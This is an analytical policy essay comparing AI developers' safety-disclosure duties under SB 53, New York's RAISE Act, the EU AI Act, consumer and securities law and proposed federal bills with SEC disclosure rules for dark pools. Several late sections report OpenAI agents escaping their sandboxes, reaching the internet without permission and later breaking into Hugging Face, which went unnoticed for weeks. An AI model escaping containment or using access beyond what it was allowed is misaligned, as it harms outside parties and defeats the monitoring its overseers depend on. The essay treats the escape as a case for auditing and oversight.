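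A discussion on the website LessWrong, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, objects that the threat of a penalty gives companies "an incentive" to "avoid talking about catastrophic risk", and an executive may find it safest to say nothing in public. The law limits this partly by making the framework and the reports compulsory. But it can't make anyone give a frank interview, and a lawyer can cut a specific sentence from a system card without leaving the card incomplete. Dark pool operators faced the same incentive under New York's Martin Act, which made a precise promise riskier than a vague one.

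The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, after lawmakers cut it from $10 million. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only from large developers. For the smallest company in that category, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law does not specify how to count violations when a company repeats one false sentence in ten documents.

California's suit accusing OpenAI of false assurances about its testing is still undecided. Judges have not yet decided what "reasonable under the circumstances" means when a company's researchers disagree about what its model can do.

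Nobody routinely inspects developers under SB 53, so the state has to trust them, and most verification depends on an investigation or a leak. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals in the state would have required outside audits, which the final law left out. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own precautions while letting government bodies verify what they claim, and concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate them.

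The Assure Act, a California bill announced in December 2026, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

### New York's version starts in January 2027

Scott Singer and colleagues report that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a different kind of law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the 2026 amendments brought most of its text close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

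Large developers will have to publish a framework and a report with each new model, and the act forbids false or misleading statements about these matters. They will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, compared with 15 days in California. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

New York also creates an office for these companies inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will file a statement identifying their owners with the office and pay for its work. New York's law, like California's, relies on filings rather than inspections. But the department has examiners who are used to asking companies for proof, and a specialised office is more likely than a general prosecutor to notice when a company hasn't filed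 a document it promised.

### In Europe, a regulator can ask for the model

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers must write technical documentation, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

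The EU's AI Act is general, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which came out in July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the act by signing the code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter commits a signatory to writing a safety framework and giving the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of its most powerful models. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The regulator can request the technical documentation, but a signatory needs to publish only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only where these would help to reduce risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on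 publishing safety frameworks, but under the European rules the fuller account remains confidential, as Form ATS was.

Confidential documents are more useful to a regulator that can test the claims in them. The AI Office can demand documents, and if these are not enough to show whether a company complies, it can evaluate the company's model. It can ask for access through the API or for the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can then order the company to fix the model, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

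Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for breaking the act's substantive rules, refusing access to a model, or giving the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

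The act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's safety. An older European consumer law directive prohibits misleading statements to consumers about a product. A developer that gave its customers a misleadingly favorable account of its model would have to answer to national consumer authorities, even if it had told the AI Office the truth.

### Advertising law needs no new statute

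In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. Under the policy the FTC has followed since 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. This requirement is especially useful for AI. When Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate, the FTC could ask for the tests behind the figure without first proving the true figure. A developer that tells consumers its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests should already have evidence for that claim.

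The FTC used these powers in five cases that it announced together in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the product's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

Since the change of administration in 2025, the FTC has continued to act against companies for what they say about their own AI, but it is less likely to act over what their customers might do with it. The agency finished the Workado case and brought others over exaggerated claims. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, however, the White House told the FTC to review earlier cases for legal theories that burdened innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, another of the five companies, whose software could write customer reviews.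 The FTC had originally objected that people could use the tool to post fake reviews, but its new leadership decided that this possibility was not a violation.

That same month President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how its ban on deception applies to AI models, and when the ban overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. He issued the order mainly to restrain the states. The argument for overriding state law is weak against SB 53's duties to publish and to be truthful, because those duties do not dictate a model's answers.

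The FTC's remedies are weak for a first offence. It usually can't fine a company for an ordinary deceptive claim, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision reduced its power to recover customers' money. It can get an order against the company, then seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks the order. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a measure under which the FTC would also enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

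States have similar laws, often with penalties for a first violation. California can collect up to $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law, and its false advertising law covers a company that should have known its claim was untrue. These laws set no minimum model size or scale of harm, so a state can use them in a case about a chatbot's pictures or a wrong accuracy figure.

An early Texas case shows what a state can ask of a developer. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a program that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces settled in September 2024 without a fine or an admission. It agreed either to explain what such figures meant and how it had calculated them whenever it used them in marketing, or to hire an independent auditor and keep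 its marketing in line with the auditor's findings. A hospital that knows how "severe" hallucinations are defined and counted can at least judge whether the figure applies to its own patients.

### Claims made to investors

Securities law applies as soon as a company raises money from investors, whether or not its shares trade on an exchange. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, forbids material falsehoods in connection with buying or selling securities. A regulator or investor using it must prove that the speaker lied or was reckless.

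The best-known AI case is that of Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. He told investors that Nate used AI to complete purchases on any retail website, and that people stepped in only in rare cases. Investors put in more than $40 million. In April 2025 the SEC sued Saniger, and federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere entered the purchases by hand.

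Testing the app from outside would have misled an investor, because a purchase arrived whether software or a person had filled in the form. According to the prosecutors, Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and told staff that the figure was a trade secret. Either the dashboard or the payroll would have shown whether people were doing the work.

The SEC's other cases are smaller. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, but people still had to help with the great majority of orders. Presto paid no penalty, partly because of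 its poor finances.

All these companies claimed to use AI that they did not have or that did far less than they said. None of the cases raised a subtle question, such as whether a real model was as safe as its developer believed. A court will find that question harder to decide, because a developer can point to test results that support its opinion.

### What changes when a developer sells shares to the public

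On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to go public. A company going public gives the SEC a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read. SEC staff review the document and ask questions, but don't check the facts. Once the statement takes effect, Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought the shares sue over any material falsehood or misleading omission in it.

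Section 11 is stricter than Rule 10b-5. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake in its registration statement, and a buyer usually doesn't have to prove that they read it. But the buyer must show that their shares came from the offering it covers.

Suppose an investor buys 100 shares at $50, and the prospectus states that the company tests every model for dangerous abilities before its staff use it. A newspaper reveals that the company skipped three models, the price falls to $40, and the investor sells. The investor can claim $10 a share, or $1,000. The company can reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had another cause, such as a drop in the whole market. If buyers of 50 million shares have the same claim, the total is $500 million, hundreds of times the most that California could collect for a single false statement under SB 53.

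Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, but they have a defence if they investigated with reasonable care and had good grounds to believe the statement. This gives them a reason to ask for evidence before the sale. Bankers and their lawyers may briefly see test results and incident logs that no customer has seen, though few of them would know how to judge a safety test.

The filing contains at least one factual claim about how Anthropic keeps itself to its mission. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The company's charter and board election records can confirm this procedural claim. Public shareholders will have almost no control over the company, so if they come to distrust its safety claims, they can sell their shares or sue but will have little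 power to vote for a change.

Many statements about AI safety are opinions, which courts treat differently from statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can be unlawful if the company doesn't hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it omits something about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. If a prospectus included Anthropic's view that Mythos 5.1 falls short of replacing the rare experts who could make a new weapon, an investor could not win just by showing that the view later proved wrong, but might win with evidence that the company had hidden a test suggesting otherwise.

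When Anthropic reported its staff survey, it mistakenly counted a researcher who had never directly answered. This was an error of fact, so in a registration statement it would be a false statement whatever the company intended. An investor would still have to prove that one missing answer was material, which seems doubtful.

A company may also mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has, as the Ninth Circuit held in 2021 in a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet. A developer that warned "our models could escape from their test environments" after an escape would be open to the same argument. Companies have some legal protection for predictions that carry proper warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection.

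System cards and blog posts usually aren't part of the registration statement, so Section 11 doesn't cover them. Investors can still sue under Rule 10b-5 if a false statement to customers affected the share price, as Barclays' shareholders did over LX. A listed company must publish regular reports, which its chief executive and chief financial officer certify. Outside accountants audit the financial statements in those reports, but no one has to audit claims about safeguards.

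### Protection for staff who report a gap

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Contracts that forbid such reports are unlawful. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give the person who made the report a monthly update on what it has done in response.

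If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A successful employee can recover legal costs. These rules would have fit the case of the Barclays senior director who allegedly lost his job after refusing to withhold a report on order routing.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover a salesperson who sees a false brochure, a contractor who labels training data, or anyone who goes straight to a newspaper. California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to the government. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable provision, so staff there depend on the state's general employment law.

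Europe's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, the SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and forbids companies from obstructing reports to it. That rule matters to AI companies even before they list their shares. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employment agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators. An employee who reports a false statement to investors that looks harmless may therefore be better placed than one who reports a dangerous model when no one has made false statements about it.

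### The federal position

No federal law specifically targets what frontier developers say. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argues that the framework works as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information reported in November that the administration refused to release information about the framework. Government testers may therefore know whether a developer's claims are right, but customers can't find out from them. A developer that takes part still has to be truthful with the government, because knowingly giving a federal agency materially false information is a crime.

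Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would make checks compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, but they differ on who would do the checking. None would override stronger state laws.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on private firms, and its text of 22 July provides for two separate checks. Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor would get access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer had published. The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises or take no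 copies. It would pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

The second check is for very large developers, which over three years have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. They would also need a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. This organisation would report at least every six months and cover models that only the company's staff use. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. If something the developer had told the government in response to an earlier report stopped being accurate, the organisation would have seven days to report that, which deals directly with the problem of descriptions going out of date.

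Industry groups object to this much access. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a trade group, opposed a June draft, arguing that its audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk. The July text partly addresses this concern with security rules and redactions. It would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms might take the work without this protection, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main check on a careless verifier.

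The July text is softer than SB 53 on false statements. It forbids a developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement, and only in the report that accompanies a new model. The head of safety who had not read her inbox would not be liable, because she did not know her statement was inaccurate and did not make it in such a report. The text also repeats California's good-faith exception, which adds little because people who knowingly make inaccurate statements are rarely acting in good faith. It is stricter than SB 53 on incidents. A developer would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation for each day, so a false report left uncorrected for 90 days could cost $90 million.

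Representative Jay Obernolte was to introduce the July version, which would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Representative Lori Trahan's later revision no longer conflicts with stronger state laws, keeps independent verifiers, and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff argued in September for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, also uses independent verification organisations. In addition, it would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, so a company that failed to satisfy the regulator could not publish a bad report and release the model anyway.

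Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes the act's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, on the need for "an outside set of eyes". Government evaluators would not depend on developers' fees, so they would avoid the conflict of interest that private auditors face. However, the government would have to hire them, and most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act on 1 January 2027, the evaluators would probably not arrive until the middle of 2028.

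The table leaves out the bills and covers the rules that now exist, including New York's, which starts in January.

| Law | Must developers disclose? | Does it forbid falsehood? | Can someone test the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes: framework, report with each new model, some incidents | Yes, on catastrophic risk and, for large developers, on following the framework | No routine right; the Attorney General can investigate |
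| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, much as in California, with faster incident reports | Yes, on similar subjects | No routine inspection; a state office receives filings |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but mostly to the regulator | Yes, in information given to the regulator; consumer law covers the public | Yes, the AI Office or experts it appoints |
| FTC Act | No general duty | Yes, on anything that matters to consumers | The FTC can demand evidence in an investigation |
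| State consumer laws | Usually no | Yes, on nearly any product claim | Attorneys general can demand evidence |
| Securities law | Yes, when a company sells shares to the public and while they are listed | Yes, on anything material to investors | The SEC can demand evidence; nobody has to test safety claims |
| Federal voluntary framework | No public disclosure | Only through the general law on false statements to the government | Yes, if the developer agrees |

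## How far does the comparison with trading venues hold?

California and New York require AI developers to publish descriptions that nobody routinely checks, much as the SEC required of trading venues. The venues' history is a good guide to AI only if the conditions that produced false descriptions there also exist at AI companies. Most of these conditions do, but the differences affect which remedies are likely to work.

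### What the two businesses share

The SEC adopted Form ATS-N partly because dark pools had become about as complex as exchanges, while traders had little information for comparing them. AI products are similarly complex. A prompt may pass through several filters, a model and a cloud company's computers before the customer gets an answer, and the customer never sees anyone else's answers.

Both kinds of company also profit from reassuring customers. Barclays expected LX's growth to be worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and a developer that persuades a hospital that its model is safe may win the contract.

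Staff at both trading venues and AI developers can make exceptions to a control. Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that customers can't avoid this "unless expressly authorized by Anthropic". OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its misuse-monitoring logs, but it can withdraw this exception for particular customers and models after written notice. There can be good reasons for such exceptions. Both companies say openly that they are possible, whereas Barclays did not adequately tell subscribers about its overrides. But customers can't learn from these policies which other customers have an exception.

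### Written rules and learned behaviour

Programmers write a dark pool's matching rules, so they can describe a change exactly. In its *ATS-N/UA*, an update to a notice from October 2023, the venue operator OneChronos announced a new procedure for breaking ties and allocating shares, and said that subscribers could choose groups of counterparties for each order.

A developer can't write a notice like that about a model's behaviour. It has to test the model to find out what training has done, and the answers vary from one try to the next.

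Reading the code would have exposed FTX's exemption for Alameda, but reading an AI model's code reveals little about what the model will do. An accurate description of its behaviour therefore has to be a measured rate of how often a particular version behaves in a given way. The comparison with trading venues is much closer for claims about safeguards and procedures, because a filter's exemption list is ordinary software and whether a committee approved a release is a yes-or-no fact.

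### Honest mistakes

When a trading venue described itself falsely, someone inside usually knew, but at an AI company everyone may believe the false statement. OpenAI's staff, for example, apparently believed before late May 2026 that their sandboxes worked. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares AI audits with audits of nuclear plants, drug manufacturers and financial statements, and points out that people understand the most advanced AI systems less well than these. It proposes auditing what the people involved understand, which earlier proposals for AI audits had left out.

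When a developer doesn't know that its claim is wrong, former employees and internal emails are less useful than they were in the trading cases. The threat of a fine can't stop a company from making a mistake it is unaware of, but it can make the company check more carefully before it makes a claim. Outside tests become more valuable, since they may reveal something the developer doesn't know.

The difference is one of degree, since Deutsche Bank's false description also came from an unnoticed error.

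### What records exist, and for how long?

eCFR's *Recordkeeping requirements for alternative trading systems*, the government's online text of the rule, requires a venue to record the time, price, size and parties of each order it executes. The venue must also list its subscribers and any owners it shares with them, so an accurate list would have shown Pipeline's connection to its affiliate. The rules published by GPO (2012), the US government's printing office, required venues to keep these records for at least three years. A venue must promptly give the SEC copies on request, according to FindLaw's *Record preservation requirements for alternative trading systems*.

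These records also have gaps. The rule requires times only to the nearest second, but most of the stale prices that researchers found in British pools lasted six milliseconds or less. The rule also doesn't require records of changes to a subscriber's rating, so Barclays could have kept every required record without keeping a history of its overrides.

AI developers delete many conversations much sooner. The retention periods below for conversations come from OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's page on its API, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers its consumer products. The period for European safety records comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and the one for New York comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

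| Record | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| A trading venue's orders | At least three years |
| OpenAI's misuse-monitoring logs for API customers | Usually up to 30 days; approved customers can keep their content out |
| Anthropic's API conversations | Not kept by default; 30 days for its most capable models; up to two years if flagged |
| Consumer conversations with Claude that a user deletes | Up to 30 more days; up to two years if flagged |
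| Anthropic's scores from the automated checks that flagged a consumer conversation | Up to seven years |
| Safety and risk records of companies that signed the EU code | At least ten years |
| Unredacted versions of reports under New York's law, from 2027 | Five years |

Anthropic's policy is to keep conversations longer if its automated checks flagged them. This makes it harder for an auditor to measure how often the checks miss something dangerous, because the evidence is in the unflagged conversations. A user who got harmful help also has a reason to delete the conversation.

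Keeping logs for 30 days can also be too short. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert 54 days after its agents first reached the internet without permission. If a filter for API customers failed unnoticed for that long, a developer that kept logs for 30 days would have lost those from the first 24 days.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether they need to keep customers' conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access in another. Each question could be innocent, but together they may point to a cyberattack. Anthropic considers 30 days of records essential for catching such attacks, and expects customers to dislike the requirement.

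OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that automatically looks for such patterns while the conversations stay on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can unlock. When the system flags a conversation, OpenAI receives the type of risk but not the conversation itself. The main exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for review. This protects customers' privacy, but an auditor checking whether the alerts were right would have to ask the customers for the conversations.

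Cloud companies make the search even harder. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the cloud company holds the retained data, so an auditor who visited only Anthropic would miss it.

Keeping every conversation for three years would be a poor solution because conversations may contain someone's medical history or a company's secrets, whereas a stock order reveals what a fund wants to buy. Developers could instead keep records that don't include what customers wrote, such as filter settings, exemptions, overrides and daily counts of screened conversations. An auditor could use these to check whether a filter was running, but would need a protected sample of conversations to check whether it made the right decisions.

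### Inspectors, customers and victims

The SEC can inspect any ATS, whereas no American regulator routinely inspects AI developers. False claims about AI may therefore last even longer than those about trading venues, unless outsiders can test them. But the SEC's power to inspect a venue doesn't mean that it has checked the venue's claims. The first page of its Form ATS-N carries a warning that the agency has not judged the accuracy of the information in the form.

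Most of the venues' subscribers were professionals who could hire analysts and question the operator in detail. But most chatbot users will never read a 200-page system card, so they depend on others to read it for them. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest that insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors could fill this role using standardised AI disclosures. For example, an insurer might charge a hospital more if its chatbot's filter had never been independently tested. Tomei and colleagues don't think market forces alone would protect society.

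Having the public as customers also helps, because many more people can try a chatbot than could trade in a dark pool, and because consumer law judges a claim by what an ordinary person would understand. Judge Kornreich gave Barclays some latitude over words like "toxic" because its customers were professionals. A developer that told the public its chatbot was "safe" would have a harder time claiming the same latitude.

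The harm in dark pools was mostly financial. Goldman Sachs could repay customers for trades at the wrong prices, but no payment could undo an attack with a biological weapon. Discovering a false claim after five years would be far worse if it concerned that kind of risk, so the argument for checking some AI claims before release is stronger than it was for trading venues.

An AI system may also harm people and companies that don't use it. A fund could leave LX, but Hugging Face could not have protected itself by choosing a different AI model. A venue's trades also provide plenty of data on small losses. But a safeguard against biological weapons may never face a real attempt, so years without an attack would be weak evidence that it works.

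### Lessons from financial auditing

*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) draws on financial auditing to argue that governments should require AI audits by professional auditors, with set standards and government oversight. In its hypothetical example, an insurer advertises "the fairest rates possible" from its AI system. An auditor with access to the system finds that it overcharges people in some parts of town because it relies on old accident data. The insurer may have believed its own advertisement, so this kind of audit is well suited to catching honest mistakes.

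Brundage and colleagues compare an AI developer's system card to a company's financial statements, and the developer's safeguards to the internal controls behind those statements. In both cases, the company writes the description and someone independent checks it. They also warn that financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, and that the public often expects more certainty than auditors promise. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from advising the company (about $27 million) than from auditing it ($25 million).

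*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adapts practices from other high-stakes industries for developers' own audit departments. Liquidnet's case shows that such departments can find failures, but may find them late. Its new owner's internal auditors discovered that the working group had disbanded, but only after nearly two years.

US bank regulators have been more cautious about applying old rules to AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announces revised guidance on banks' statistical and financial models, which excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* quotes the regulators' statement that a bank's own risk management should still guide its controls on tools outside the guidance. The regulators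 also plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. Their decision to exclude these systems is a reason to adapt existing rules before applying them to AI, but it doesn't count against audits.

### A disclosure item for an AI safeguard

Part III, Item 13 of Form ATS-N is a useful model because it covers the kind of label that Barclays' staff changed. An operator that sorts orders into categories must explain how it does so, how long each category lasts, and "any procedures for overriding" a category. It must also say whether the sorting is the same for every subscriber. If it tells anyone their category, it must say whether they can contest it.

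A similar item for an AI safeguard could read as follows.

1. What does the safeguard detect, and what does it do then?
2. Does it cover every model, product and route of access, including use by the company's own staff? If not, list what it leaves out.
3. Are any customers or staff exempt? If so, state how many, why, and who approved each exemption.
4. Can anyone switch it off, loosen it or change a customer's risk rating? If so, state who, how the company records each change, and how many changes they made last quarter.
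5. How does the company measure whether it works? Give the test, its date, the version of the model and the failure rate.
6. Announce any loosening 30 days in advance. Report other changes within 30 days of the end of the quarter, and correct errors promptly.

Form ATS-N requires 30 days' notice of any material change. Question 6 differs because a developer that discovers a new jailbreak should be able to block it the same day. Some answers could also help attackers, so the developer might give the exact settings only to the regulator and publish the rest.

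The SEC estimates that Form ATS-N takes about 128 hours to complete, or about three hours for each of its 43 items. A developer would need longer to answer these questions the first time if it had not already been counting overrides or testing its filters.

If Barclays had answered these questions honestly about Liquidity Profiling in 2012, it would have had to tell every subscriber, in response to question 4, that staff could move a trader from bucket 0 to bucket 5. It had no formal procedure for documenting overrides, so it would also have had to start one or admit that it couldn't give a number. If it had falsely answered that nobody could loosen a rating, subscribers could not have known, but an inspector with the trading records could have found out.

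In early May 2026, OpenAI's answers about its sandboxes would have been less revealing. The company would probably have written that the sandboxes kept its models off the internet, and believed it. Nobody is known to have granted the models an exemption, so questions 3 and 4 would not have helped. Question 5 might have helped, because OpenAI would have had to say so if it had never tested the sandboxes against models that were trying to get out.

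The first answer became false with the escape on 26 May. Under a rule like Form ATS-N's, OpenAI would have had to correct the answer promptly after discovering the error, but the people who could have corrected it did not understand the warning signs until July. An inspector who examined the network logs in June could have found the unauthorised access weeks before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

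### Do disclosure duties make claims vaguer?

As with SB 53 and New York's Martin Act, the risk of a penalty gives a company a reason to say less. It could replace a claim that might turn out to be wrong, such as "Our filter stops 99% of dangerous requests", with one that is almost impossible to disprove, such as "we take misuse seriously". Brundage and colleagues report that developers' claims about how well their safeguards work are already often vague, and give this as one reason outside reviewers mostly measure what models do instead of confirming specific claims. Heavier penalties could make developers' claims even vaguer, and the public might end up with true but useless statements.

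A regulator can decide how specific the answers have to be. According to The Investment Lawyer, the SEC added more yes-or-no questions to Form ATS-N to make venues easier to compare. Operators must answer in detail unless an item calls only for a summary. If an AI developer were asked "Are any customers exempt?", "We take misuse seriously" would not answer the question. Judging companies against outside standards, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would also help.

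The comparison with trading venues holds better for facts than for measurements. Suppose one developer's filter blocks 99% of a set of crude requests, and another's blocks 90% of a set written by experts. The second filter may well be better, but it looks ten times worse because it missed 10% of its test instead of 1%. A regulator could make both developers use the same test, but someone outside the companies would have to keep writing new requests for it.
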